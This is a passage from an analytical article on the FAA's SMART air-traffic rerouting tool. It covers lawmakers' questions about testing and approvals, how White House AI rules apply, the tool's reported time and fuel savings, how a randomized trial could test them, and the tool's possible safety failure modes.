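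The FAA's public description does not fully answer that last question. A controller who sees a conflict between two aircraft can change a route to keep them apart. It is less clear what happens if the controller thinks the next half-hour will be too busy for ten extra flights. The traffic manager has already decided otherwise, and may know more about the wider traffic but less about how the sector's controllers are coping.

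On oversight, the lawmakers asked what data the FAA would collect during the planned 90-day evaluation, who would judge it and what result would count as success. They also asked whether the agency records accepted and rejected recommendations in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar system. Acceptances are evidently counted somewhere, because Delta could report Atlanta's for 4 November. A record of the reasons for refusals would be more useful, since it would show what the software gets wrong.

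Ryan reported that McClain Delaney asked the FAA to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong". Many people handle a reroute before a controller clears it, so each can assume another has checked it carefully. Investigators would need to know what each person saw and approved.

The lawmakers described the timetable inconsistently. Their letter refers to a 90-day evaluation before wider deployment, but Ocasio-Cortez said in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026) that the FAA planned "to expand nationwide in the following 90 days". The November expansion was early under the letter's timetable but on schedule under hers.

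The lawmakers asked for answers by 19 October, ten days after the date of their letter. That is very little time to write careful replies to so many questions, but enough to send documents that already exist. Several of the questions are requests for documents that the FAA should have completed before the launch if the rules behind them applied.

### The in-service decision

The FAA buys equipment and software under its own rules, called the Acquisition Management System. Under those rules, an in-service decision is the formal approval to put a new product into operational use. Before giving it, officials normally check that testing is complete, staff have procedures and training, someone can maintain the product, and someone is responsible for any remaining safety problems and has a plan to address them.

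The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had made the in-service decision before SMART's first use, and if so, who made it and on what basis. With large systems, the agency has usually tried the product at one or a few key sites, then made the in-service decision before taking it to the rest of the country. Washington could have been such a site, so using SMART there before the decision would not necessarily have broken the FAA's rules.

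The question therefore matters more for the November expansion than for the September launch. If Washington was the trial site, the FAA would normally have reviewed the results and made its decision before extending SMART to 22 centers. The agency might instead argue that SMART is a service, or one function of FMDS, and so needs no separate decision. The FAA could resolve the question by naming the approval it relied on and the date.

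### Safety Risk Management

Safety Risk Management is the FAA's procedure for identifying and documenting hazards before it changes the air traffic system. A panel describes the change, lists what could go wrong, estimates how severe and how likely each outcome is, rates the risk, and decides how to reduce it. The panel normally includes people whose work the change will affect. Managers then sign a document accepting the remaining risk.

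Suppose SMART overestimates how many aircraft a sector can handle in a storm and recommends sending ten more flights through it. A panel would ask how bad the worst credible outcome is and how often the error might occur. It would also look at the existing protections, such as the sector alert, the traffic manager's review and the controller's ability to hold or turn aircraft. If they seemed too weak at busy times, the panel could require another, such as a limit on how many flights SMART may move into one sector at once.

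A panel can also conclude that a change adds no new hazard. That is probably the FAA's best case for SMART, because traffic managers already reroute flights every day and people still approve each change. Asking for a copy of the panel's document would still be a modest request, because even a short one would have to explain the conclusion and be signed.

If a panel did meet, it seems to have met without representatives of NATCA, since the union said it had no part in testing or implementing the tool. Individual controllers could still have taken part. But a panel without traffic managers from busy facilities might easily miss how people use such advice at the end of a long shift.

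### What the White House memorandum requires

The lawmakers also cited M-25-21, a memorandum issued on 3 April 2025 by Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), mostly pushes agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles. The lawmakers were therefore holding the administration to its own fairly permissive policy.

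The stricter part applies to "high-impact" AI. For each such use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks.
- Complete a written impact assessment before deployment.
- Keep monitoring the AI for poor performance, security problems and changes in how people use it.
- Train the operators to interpret its output and manage the risks, with training specific to that system.
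- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and take account of it.

An agency cannot avoid testing by citing a supplier's trade secrets. If ASI would not share its code or models, the FAA could feed SMART past traffic data and study the recommendations, or give ASI a set of test data and examine the results.

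The impact assessment has to compare the AI's expected benefit with existing agency processes. For SMART, that would mean comparing it with TFMS and the people who use it. The assessment must also cover the quality of the data, the costs, and when the agency will reassess the tool. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the tool's development has to review the assessment, and the person accepting the risk has to sign it. Beyer's demand for independently verified stress testing may go further than the memorandum, which does not require a reviewer from outside the government.

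Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. SMART launched more than five months after that date, so the FAA could not rely on the transition period. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The call for a pause therefore has some basis in policy, but only if SMART is high-impact and the FAA failed to follow the practices, neither of which the lawmakers have shown.

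The department's Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system's risks and find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Wanting to launch by a certain date would not justify a waiver on its own. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew it every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days.

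The memorandum does not require agencies to publish their test results or impact assessments, so the FAA could in principle have followed every practice without the lawmakers seeing the paperwork. It also gives the public no enforceable rights, so passengers and members of Congress cannot use it by itself to force a pause. OMB can ask the department for its records, but OMB is part of the same administration.

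### Does SMART count as high-impact?

The lawmakers wrote that the memorandum puts AI used in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" in the high-impact category. They quoted the entry accurately but left out its opening words, "safety-critical functions of," which introduce a list of several kinds of infrastructure ending with traffic control. On the most natural reading, AI in a traffic control system is high-impact only when it serves a safety-critical function.

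Even then, the classification is a presumption that the department can rebut. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, human safety or critical infrastructure. Vought notes that AI can contribute to a decision in one of the listed areas without meeting this test.

The best argument against including SMART is that its output only starts a discussion. Specialists, the Command Center and local managers all examine a recommendation, and an airline can decline the new route. If these reviewers check the weather and traffic themselves, the decision rests on their own analysis. Their decision is also a plan, and a controller still has to keep the aircraft apart. On this view, that separation is the safety-critical function, and SMART has no part in it.

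The first argument for including SMART is that flow management serves safety. Traffic managers limit the number of flights in a sector partly because a controller can safely handle only so many, so a tool that helps set that limit affects safety even if it never separates two aircraft. The definition also requires the tool's output to be "a" principal basis, not the only one. Atlanta-area facilities accepted 86 percent of the recommendations they received on 4 November. If SMART first suggested those changes and managers mostly agreed, its output was a large part of the reason for them.

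AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so human approval does not settle whether SMART is high-impact. Duffy's description of SMART as "dumb AI" would not exempt it either, because under the memorandum no system is too simple to count as AI. The FAA could exempt SMART on technical grounds only by showing that people wrote all the rules governing its behavior and that it learned nothing from data. The FAA's own description of the tool as analyzing its inputs "using AI" would weaken that argument.

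Whether SMART counts as high-impact may also depend on how it is used, because the requirements apply to AI functions rather than to whole information systems. Advice to move a departure next spring from 5:00 to 5:20 has little direct effect on safety, while advice to send ten flights through a neighboring sector this afternoon has more. The department could reasonably treat only the second as high-impact.

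SMART's same-day reroutes probably do count under the testing rules. The case would be weaker if the Washington specialists reanalyzed each recommendation from scratch, but the FAA has not described what they do. The department could have concluded otherwise in good faith, but most of the positions it could have taken should have left a written record.

| How the department might treat SMART | What it needs under the memorandum | What it has to publish |
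|---|---|---|
| High-impact | Records of the seven practices, with testing and an impact assessment before deployment | An entry in its AI inventory |
| High-impact, with one or more practices waived | A written finding by the Chief AI Officer, based on a risk assessment | A summary of the waiver and the reasons |
| In a listed category, but not high-impact | A written explanation to the Chief AI Officer | A summary of the decision and the reasons |
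| A pilot | Certification by the Chief AI Officer | No separate summary |
| Outside the listed categories | No special document | An entry in its AI inventory |

The last row shows the only way to avoid almost all of the paperwork. The department would have to decide that flow management is not a safety-critical function of traffic control, in which case the presumption would not apply.

Each agency has to update its AI inventory at least once a year and post a public version. The entry for SMART is the natural place to look for its classification. A tool that went into use in September may not appear until the next annual edition, though agencies can update sooner.

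### The exception for pilots

A pilot program is exempt from the seven practices if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer must certify that it may go ahead. When possible, people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

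In September, SMART fitted the first condition fairly well. The FAA was using it for flights at three airports and planned to evaluate it for 90 days, and the lawmakers called Washington the "pilot test region". Airlines can decline a reroute, which is a form of opting out. But if the lawmakers' sources are right that some staff had a few days' notice or none, those employees could hardly have made an informed choice. The department might answer that traffic control cannot work if each employee chooses whether to take part, and the words "when possible" allow for such an exception.

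The exception is much harder to use after 10 November. A tool available to all 22 en route centers is no longer limited in scale, however few flights it moves each day. The FAA also intends to keep SMART for years, so it would have to treat the 90-day evaluation as separate from what follows to call the duration limited.

The expansion might require a reassessment even if the FAA had completed every practice before the launch. Impact assessments must state when the agency will reassess a tool after a "significant modification", which can include a significant change in its scope. From tests based on summer thunderstorms around Washington, the FAA would learn little about how the tool performs in Denver snow or San Francisco low cloud.

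If SMART is high-impact and the department certified it as a pilot in September, the department would have needed either the full set of practices or a waiver by November. The FAA had seven weeks to do that work while running the trial. It may have prepared everything in advance, but its public announcements contain no sign of it.

### The answers so far

On 13 October, Duffy publicly assured controllers would stay in charge, addressing the fear that software would take over their job. He did not address whether anyone had tested the software, which was mainly what the lawmakers had asked about. Shepardson reported that Bedford had earlier told Reuters SMART would be "transformational", which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the tool is too modest to need much scrutiny.

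The FAA's next major public step was to announce the national expansion, three weeks after the deadline for answers. Ryan noted that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote to the agency again. They said they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART before extending it nationwide. The wording does not make clear whether the FAA had replied at all. Representative Rick Larsen of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, led this letter. A release listed by Targeted News Service, which distributes official statements, also names Ocasio-Cortez and McClain Delaney, who led the October letter.

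The November letter contains less about rules and is more pointed. Its signers asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what backups would keep air traffic control working if the tool failed. They criticized the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system", The Jerusalem Post reported. This again went beyond what they knew, because the FAA may have run tests that it had not shown them. But they had more reason to be impatient by then, since the agency had had six weeks to produce a document and had used the time to expand the system.

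The signers also pointed to reports of possible FAA reprisals against staff who had objected to the fast rollout on safety grounds. These allegations are separate from the whistleblower complaint that Senator Cantwell raised in May, which concerned other software. If true, they would undermine the FAA's safety procedures, because a hazard panel can only consider problems that staff are willing to mention.

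The letter also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion. The stop lasted nearly five hours and led to cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause. It attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and says SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to Ryan. That explanation is consistent with the fact that people relay SMART's recommendations, and the timing alone is not evidence against it.

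The question about backups is still worth asking, though the current backup is probably adequate. If SMART stops working, traffic managers can go back to TFMS and the methods they used in August. They will lose that option when the FAA retires TFMS, which it wants to do by the end of 2028. By then, managers will depend on FMDS and may have had less practice planning without automated recommendations.

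The FAA declined to comment on the November letter and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers, who had asked for answers by 30 November.

### The request for an outside review

Some of the same lawmakers had also sought a review from outside the FAA. On 13 October, 23 Democratic members of the House transportation committee asked GAO to review SMART, according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026). Larsen and Representative André Carson of Indiana, the senior Democrat on the aviation subcommittee, led the request, according to a release listed by Targeted News Service. They wrote as members of the minority, not on behalf of the full committee.

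The lawmakers wanted GAO to examine the tool and the FAA's plan for introducing it to front-line workers in control towers and airline operations centers. In their letter, they said SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

Generative AI, such as a chatbot, is known to hallucinate, which means it can produce convincing statements with no basis in its data. The concern about hallucination is reasonable only if part of SMART uses a language model. The FAA could settle the question by saying whether any part does.

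GAO would be well placed to check because it has a legal right to agency records and can assign specialists to read a hazard analysis or test report that the FAA might not want to release. It also gives requests from a committee's senior minority member priority over ordinary members' requests. But its reviews often take a year or more. Even if GAO accepted the request at once, its findings would probably come long after the 90-day evaluation, so the review could not replace the documents the lawmakers wanted in October.

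Johnsson also wrote that the program would face greater scrutiny if Democrats won the House in the November elections. Politics may help explain the sharp tone on both sides, but it does not affect whether the FAA completed the reviews, which the agency could show with a few signed and dated documents.

| Subject | Documented | Only asserted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Lawmakers asked for evidence in October and again in November. The FAA's 10 November announcement did not address testing. | Lawmakers call SMART "largely untested". ASI calls its technology "commercially proven". | Which tests the FAA ran before the launch, and the results |
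| FAA approvals | The FAA has formal procedures for approving new systems and recording hazards. | Lawmakers suggest that the FAA may have shortened its reviews. | Whether the FAA made an in-service decision or signed a hazard document for SMART |
| White House rules | Safety-critical functions of traffic control are presumed high-impact. High-impact AI needs testing before deployment. | Duffy calls SMART "dumb AI". | How the department classified SMART, and whether it granted a waiver or certified a pilot |
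| Training and consultation | Lawmakers were still asking about training in late November. | Beyer says controllers had no training or say in the design. NATCA says it had no role. | Who received training, and what it covered |
| Evaluation | The FAA announced national use on day 50 of a planned 90. | Lawmakers say the expansion came without proper validation. | What result would have counted as a failure |
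| Treatment of staff | Lawmakers raised the issue in writing. | Reports describe possible retaliation against employees. | Whether it happened |
| Outages | A nationwide ground stop followed the expansion by three days. | The FAA says SMART played no part in it. | What backup plan the FAA has for a failure of SMART |
| Outside review | 23 House Democrats asked GAO for one. | They say SMART might "hallucinate". | Whether GAO has agreed to do it |

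## Whether the tool saves time and fuel

The FAA has published one set of results for SMART. On 10 November it said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights since the September launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, Ryan reported. The total savings over those 50 days were 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons, enough fuel to keep a Boeing 737 in the air for roughly 18 hours. Ryan repeated the same figures on 24 November, two weeks into national use.

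The average savings of ten minutes and 80 gallons are consistent with each other. They work out to 480 gallons an hour, while a 737 burns very roughly 800. Two things could explain the difference: many flights at Reagan National use smaller regional jets, which burn less, and some of the ten minutes may have been saved on the ground. A 737 that saved six minutes in the air and four at the gate, for example, would save about 80 gallons.

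The totals are very small relative to the traffic. The FAA did not compare its 180 reroutes with the number of flights in the same airspace, but Washington's three main airports handle very roughly 2,000 takeoffs and landings a day, or 100,000 in 50 days. By that estimate, SMART rerouted about one flight in 550, and the 30 hours average about one second per flight across all the traffic.

The 180 flights may not all have been in the Washington area. Pope says they were, but Delta counted 29 SMART reroutes around Atlanta on 4 November alone. If the FAA included those, they made up about a sixth of its total; otherwise, the tool had moved more flights than the agency reported.

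At Airlines for America's average cost of $100.76 a minute, the 30 hours were worth about $181,000 to the airlines. A year at that pace would save them $1.3 million, while the ASI contract averages $73 million a year. To match the contract's cost, SMART would have to produce about 200 such reroutes a day, which is less than half a percent of the country's daily traffic. The comparison is harsh on SMART because the contract also pays for FMDS, and the FAA has to replace its old system anyway. The small total is therefore weak evidence against the tool. Its value depends more on whether the reroutes really saved ten minutes each on average, and whether the next 10,000 would save as much as the first 180.

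### Ten minutes compared with what?

Calculating what a reroute saved requires an estimate of how long the original route would have taken, because the flight never flew it. The FAA has not explained its method, but the simplest one is to subtract the predicted time on the new route from the predicted time on the old one.

That method can count savings that would have happened without SMART. Controllers often let pilots take a more direct route when traffic allows, so flights regularly take less time than their filed plans. If a flight would have received a six-minute shortcut anyway, a SMART reroute that is ten minutes faster than the filed plan saves only four minutes.

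The only example the FAA has given, which it described to The Dallas Morning News, is a shorter and faster route for a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth. Cargo airlines do much of their flying at night, when the sky is emptier and a pilot who asks for a direct route has a good chance of getting it. The FAA did not say when the flight left, how many minutes it saved, or whether the change was related to congestion. The example shows that the tool can find a better route for an aircraft, but dispatchers and controllers could already do that before September.

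Selecting the routes with the largest estimated savings also tends to overstate the savings. Suppose the software examines many alternative routes that would save nothing on average, and its estimates of the saving have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If specialists forward only the routes with an estimated saving above five minutes, about 31 percent qualify, and their estimated savings average 11 minutes even though their true average is zero. SMART is very unlikely to be this inaccurate, since a shorter route usually does save something. But any tool that ranks options by its own forecasts and then reports those forecasts as results will overstate the savings to some extent.

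The FAA can partly check whether the tool saves time. It can compare the forecasts for the new routes with actual landing times, and it can estimate roughly how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its old route by looking at other flights that stayed on that route at about the same time.

Even if the average saving of ten minutes is correct for these 180 flights, it would not apply to the rest. Traffic managers presumably began with the reroutes that saved the most time, so later ones should save less. Multiplying ten minutes by the country's 45,000 daily flights would probably overstate the total savings by a lot.

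### Refusals and other flights

The FAA did not say how many recommendations people turned down. The only public figures are Atlanta's for 4 November, when facilities accepted 50 of 58. Specialists in Washington can also reject a recommendation earlier, when they consider whether to pass it along, according to The Jerusalem Post. If they discarded nine out of ten, for example, the tool would take a lot of staff time for each useful reroute.

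The agency also reported savings only for the rerouted flights. If some of SMART's reroutes took a flight out of a queue, as in the 40-flight example, the flights behind it also saved time and the FAA has understated the benefit. But a rerouted flight may join another queue and delay the flights behind it there. Measuring the overall effect requires the change in delay for every flight in the area, which the FAA has not published for SMART.

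### What Alaska Airlines found

Flyways, the ASI product that helps dispatchers choose routes, has been in use for much longer. Alaska Airlines adopted it in 2021 after a trial in which the suggested routes saved an average of 5.3 minutes of flight time and nearly half a million gallons of fuel in total, according to Popular Science's *The FAA just made East Coast flight routes shorter*. The article does not give the number of flights or the method of comparison.

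The two results allow a rough estimate of the sample size. A plane burning 800 gallons an hour uses about 71 gallons in 5.3 minutes, so half a million gallons corresponds to around 7,000 flights. Alaska now operates that many in less than five days. So unless the trial was very short, the 5.3 minutes is probably an average for flights that took a new route, not for all of Alaska's flights. This average has the same problem as the FAA's ten-minute figure, because dispatchers chose which suggestions to use.

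Alaska's more recent annual figures, which Rose reported, are also hard to compare with SMART's because they imply at most about 50 gallons of fuel saved for each hour saved, against 480 for SMART. Until Alaska explains how it calculated the hours, the fuel total is the better guide, because an airline keeps good records of the fuel it buys and burns.

Still, three airlines have bought the software and Alaska Airlines has kept using it for five years, which is decent evidence that its routes help the airlines that use them.

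### Why one airline's savings may not add up

Some flights can save time and fuel without delaying others. If Flyways finds a better tailwind over Montana on a quiet night, the flight arrives early and no other aircraft has to wait. A hundred airlines could do the same, and their savings would add up.

In crowded airspace, by contrast, saving time for one flight can delay others by more in total. Suppose a gap between two storms can take one flight every four minutes, and a steady stream already fills it. An airline gets one more flight into the stream, avoiding a detour that would take ten minutes longer. The ten flights behind it each wait another four minutes. The airline correctly records a saving of ten minutes, but the flights as a group lose 30.

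An airline cannot tell these cases apart from its own records, because most of the waiting flights belong to other companies. The problem also would not show up much while only one airline had the software, but it grows as more airlines compete for the same gaps. The FAA can avoid this only if SMART's recommendations take the waiting flights into account.

### NASA's trials in Texas

The closest thing to an area-wide measurement comes from NASA. In bad weather, airlines and controllers usually negotiate reroutes by voice, one flight at a time. NASA built a tool that looks for departures that could save time on a slightly different route. According to NASA, the tool shows the route to the airline, which decides whether to take it and coordinates with air traffic control digitally. NASA says American and Southwest used the tool's predictions to choose other takeoff routes at busy times.

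NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* summarizes four years of live use at Dallas-Fort Worth, Dallas Love Field and Houston. Each rerouted flight saved close to an hour of total delay across all flights in the area. In Houston, the software identified 3,870 candidates for rerouting in fiscal year 2025, and airlines approved 62 percent of them. It predicted the departure runway correctly more than 90 percent of the time, and its predicted departure times were more accurate than those of TFMS, the FAA's existing system, at every airport evaluated.

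Saving an hour per reroute is believable. Taking one flight out of a departure line with three-minute gaps saves each flight behind it three minutes, which adds up to an hour if there are 20 of them. The comparison with TFMS is useful because TFMS is the system SMART has to improve on.

The totals are harder to reconcile. Sixty-two percent of 3,870 is about 2,400 approvals. If each had saved an hour, Houston alone would have saved 2,400 hours in a year, but NASA projects only about 1,800 hours a year for the ten largest terminal areas combined. Many approved flights probably never flew the new route, because controllers could not fit them in or the delay had already cleared. The projection may also subtract the extra flying time on longer routes. Airline approvals, including Atlanta's 50 acceptances, are a poor substitute for a count of completed reroutes.

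NASA calls its results "unambiguous", which is too strong for a summary that describes no comparison group. Its staff also evaluated a tool they had developed. However, they measured delay across the whole area and reported how often airlines declined reroutes, and the FAA has done neither for SMART as a whole. The trials make it more likely that digital rerouting can reduce delays around a busy airport. But they covered only departures in two metropolitan areas and used different software, so their results cannot be used to estimate SMART's savings.

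### A test that could settle it

Comparing delays before and after 21 September would be misleading. Delays usually drop in the fall as summer thunderstorms fade. The FAA had also ordered flight cuts at Chicago and New York, and it introduced more direct East Coast routes designed for GPS navigation, which Popular Science says can save time and fuel. The nationwide ground stop of 13 November would instead increase delays in the later period.

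A better test would switch the tool on and off at random. Each evening, the FAA could toss a coin for a region to decide whether specialists would send out SMART's advice the next day. On "off" days, the software would keep running and storing its recommendations, but managers would work as they did in August. Over enough days, the "on" and "off" days would have a similar mix of storms, holidays and staff shortages.

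The FAA could instead turn the tool on at some centers and off at others, but a reroute often moves a flight from one center to its neighbor, so the tool would still affect traffic at the "off" centers. Grouping neighboring centers reduces this problem but leaves only a handful of groups to compare. If the FAA alternates days, managers may apply on Tuesday what they learned from using the tool on Monday, which would make its benefit look smaller than it is.

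Adjusting for weather and demand makes the comparison more precise. A simple version is

$$D_i = a + b\,T_i + c\,W_i + g\,Q_i + e_i$$

where $D_i$ is the average delay on day $i$, $T_i$ is 1 if the tool was on and 0 if it was off, $W_i$ is a score for the weather, $Q_i$ is the number of scheduled flights, and $e_i$ is everything else. The tool's effect is $b$, which is negative if it reduces delay. The weather score and flight count should come from forecasts and schedules made before the day starts. If analysts instead used the number of flights that actually flew, they could adjust away part of the effect they were looking for.

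The FAA would also have to choose its measures in advance. With 20 independent measures and the usual 5 percent threshold, a tool that does nothing has a 64 percent chance of appearing to change at least one. The agency promises better "system-wide performance" in its fact sheet, so the main measure should be the average delay of all flights in the region, including those that were not moved. The second measure could be fuel use, based on airlines' records of what each aircraft burned. The FAA also needs a fixed baseline for delay, so that extra padding in the timetable does not count as an improvement.

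### How many days it would take

The number of days depends on how small a change the FAA wants to detect and how much delays vary from day to day. For a 5 percent threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the usual approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of days in each group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the daily average delay, and $d$ is the fall in delay, both in minutes. Assume that $\sigma$ is 10 minutes, and that adjusting for weather and demand cuts it to 5. Both values are invented, though not unreasonable for a region with frequent storms.

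| Fall in average delay | Total days without adjustment | Total days with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3,200 | 800 |
| 2 minutes | 800 | 200 |
| 3 minutes | 356 | 90 |
| 4 minutes | 200 | 50 |

On these assumptions, the planned 90-day evaluation could have detected a three-minute fall around Washington if the FAA had run it this way. A one-minute fall would take more than two years to detect, even with the adjustment. Bad weather often lasts several days, which makes neighboring days alike and somewhat increases the time needed.

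But SMART was rerouting far too few flights to cut the average delay by three minutes. Even a two-minute cut across 2,000 daily flights would mean removing 4,000 minutes of delay a day. That would take 400 reroutes a day if each saved 10 minutes, like the FAA's, or about 67 if each saved an hour across the area, as NASA found in Texas. The tool was producing fewer than four a day, so any visible change in Washington's average delay this fall, good or bad, almost certainly had some other cause.

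At this low level of use, the FAA could learn more by tossing a coin for each recommendation. It would send half as usual and withhold the other half, and analysts would compare how late the two groups of flights landed. If landing times vary with a standard deviation of 15 minutes and a reroute saves ten minutes, the test needs 72 flights when everyone accepts the advice. Refusals shrink the measured difference, because a fair comparison includes every flight for which the FAA sent advice, whether or not it changed route. With the 62 percent approval that NASA saw in Houston, the test needs 188 flights.

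SMART would have generated that many in about a month at its early pace. The FAA could therefore have withheld a few reroutes a day to check its ten-minute figure before the national expansion. It still could, because the software can easily withhold recommendations.

This smaller trial would provide little information about the other flights in the area, so the day-by-day test would still be worth running once SMART moves hundreds of flights a day. National coverage would then be an advantage. If the FAA tossed a separate coin each day for each of eight well-separated regions, it would collect 800 regional days in 100 calendar days, enough to detect a one-minute fall if delays in the regions were independent. The trial would need to run somewhat longer because delays are not fully independent: an aircraft that leaves Atlanta late can also leave Denver late the same afternoon.

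## Whether a planning tool that people review can affect safety

The FAA says that SMART neither controls aircraft nor replaces controllers. Most critics accept this but argue that its advice still affects the number and timing of aircraft that controllers have to handle. In their October letter, published by the Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez, lawmakers worried about the effect on "already overburdened airspace and air traffic controllers".

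The FAA's fact sheet supports part of that argument. In it, the FAA writes that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated and that "SMART helps them do that". If the tool's advice can help with separation, bad advice can also make it harder.

The agency has also treated the amount of traffic as a safety matter. In November 2025 it ordered a cut in flights at 40 airports, starting at 4 percent and due to reach 10 percent a week later. The FAA based the order partly on confidential reports from pilots and controllers, and said its data showed "increased stress on the system, which increases risk". It is harder to judge how likely a bad forecast is to get past everyone who could catch it.

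### A sector that fills unexpectedly

Suppose a sector has a threshold of 18 aircraft, and at three o'clock SMART forecasts that it will hold 16 at five o'clock. Six flights that should have crossed the sector earlier then leave 20 minutes late, so it holds 22 at five.

To show how this affects the controller, this example assumes that each aircraft spends 12 minutes in the sector and needs 36 seconds of the controller's attention during that time. Both numbers are invented. The last column counts the pairs of aircraft that could in principle conflict.

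| Aircraft in the sector | Seconds of work per minute | Pairs of aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 120 |
| 18 | 54 | 153 |
| 22 | 66 | 231 |

With 22 aircraft, the controller gets 66 seconds of work every minute and is 90 seconds behind after 15 minutes. The number of pairs of aircraft is almost double the forecast. Most pairs will never come near each other, but the controller has to be sure of that. Controllers usually cope by dropping less urgent work, such as pilots' requests for shortcuts, so an overload like this is very unlikely to cause a collision by itself, but it leaves less time to notice a misheard instruction.

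SMART forecasts 16 aircraft in a sector that can take 18, so it makes no recommendation. The FAA's promise that people review every recommendation therefore doesn't help in this case, and other safeguards have to catch the error.

| Time | What could reveal the problem | What staff could do |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | An airline reports the late departures, and TFMS predicts more than 18 aircraft | Hold a few flights at their gates |
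| 3:30 to 4:00 | The late flights take off, and TFMS updates its count | Reroute some flights, or find a second controller |
| 4:30 | Supervisors see the neighboring sectors filling | Split the sector, or space out the traffic |
| 5:00 | The sector controller has too much to do | Slow, turn or hold aircraft, and ask neighboring sectors to stop sending more |

Staff only have to remove four flights to get back to the threshold. A traffic manager can easily do that at four o'clock, but at five much of the work falls to the controller who is already overloaded.

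Controllers are still the last safeguard. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that controllers' current tools predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them. A mistake in SMART therefore does not automatically carry over into a controller's decision about how to keep two aircraft apart.

The congestion alerts are a good safeguard for now because TFMS counts traffic separately from SMART. They may become weaker after FMDS, which includes SMART, replaces TFMS. If the alerts and the recommendations then come from the same predictions, an underestimate of traffic would prevent both.

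An overload of this size would be uncommon but not extremely rare. Suppose the forecast of 16 comes from 32 flights, each with an even chance of being in the sector at five o'clock. If their timing errors are independent, 22 or more will be there about one time in 40. The chance of more than 18 is 19 percent, which is surprisingly high for a forecast that looks comfortably below the threshold. Both chances are higher in a storm.

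### Bad data, crowded detours and attacks

Missing data can be more dangerous than data that is obviously wrong. If ten aircraft drop out of a feed, the software may treat a stretch of airspace as empty and recommend sending more flights through it. Old weather data can cause a similar mistake, since a storm moving at 30 knots travels ten nautical miles in 20 minutes, far enough to close a gap between two storms.

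The best protection against missing flight data is an automatic check that compares the number of flights received with the number expected and withholds advice when too many are missing. The FAA has not said whether SMART has one. Without one, a local manager looking at live radar could notice the missing aircraft before approving a reroute. If the manager did not notice them, the controller would see them when the rerouted flights approached the sector.

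In the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, a flood of data disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 en route centers, according to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. SMART did not cause this, but any planning tool that relies on live aircraft positions could lose some of that data in a similar failure.

SMART could also create congestion by moving too many flights onto one route. Suppose it recommends sending ten flights around a full sector and through a neighboring one where 12 are already expected. If the airlines accept all ten detours, the second sector will have 22 flights. Well-designed software would count each accepted detour before offering the next, but some dispatchers may take longer to reply, and others may choose the same sector on their own. TFMS would raise an alert once it had the new routes. If the flights were still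 on the ground, managers could reroute some of them again with little disruption.

A hazard panel could require a hard limit on how many flights SMART may send through one sector. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), its guide to managing safety in air traffic control, includes a "safety order of precedence". Such orders rank designing out a hazard first and procedures and training last, so a hard limit would be better than telling reviewers to watch for crowded detours.

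A cyberattack on SMART would not give the attacker control of a radar screen. Duffy said on the evening of the ground stop that the tool is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the main systems controllers use to track flights (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). An attacker could influence traffic only through the people who read SMART's advice.

Reviewers would probably notice a route through closed airspace. They would have more trouble noticing that someone had raised the capacity of a few sectors from 18 to 22 aircraft, since each reroute would look reasonable. TFMS would still use its own thresholds and could issue an alert one to two hours before the overload, which is another reason to keep it independent of SMART. An attacker could also shut SMART down, which would pose the same danger as any other outage.

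### What happened when other systems failed in 2023

Two failures in 2023 show how much disruption can come from systems that do not keep aircraft apart. The first, on 11 January, affected the US system that sends safety notices to pilots. AviTrader reports that the FAA found a corrupt file in the main system and another in the backup. The agency tried a 90-minute restart before the morning rush, but it went wrong. The FAA stopped domestic departures nationwide at about 7:30 a.m. and lifted the order at 8:50.

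The stop lasted less than an hour and a half, but airlines had scheduled more than 21,000 flights that day. Fortune (2023) reported that between 30 and 40 percent of flights were delayed at airports in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and Atlanta. The FAA later determined that contract staff had accidentally deleted files while trying to fix the database, according to Schaper (2023).

Britain's failure happened on 28 August. NATS, the company that runs most of the country's air traffic control, uses software to convert airlines' flight plans into a form that its controllers' systems can read. One plan included two navigation points about 4,000 nautical miles apart that had the same name. The software could not work out which part of the route crossed Britain, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong information. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down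 too. This all took less than 20 seconds.

NATS had about four hours of flight data stored. After that, staff had to enter flight plans by hand, at roughly 60 an hour instead of the usual 400 or so. NATS limited the number of flights to what controllers could safely handle, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

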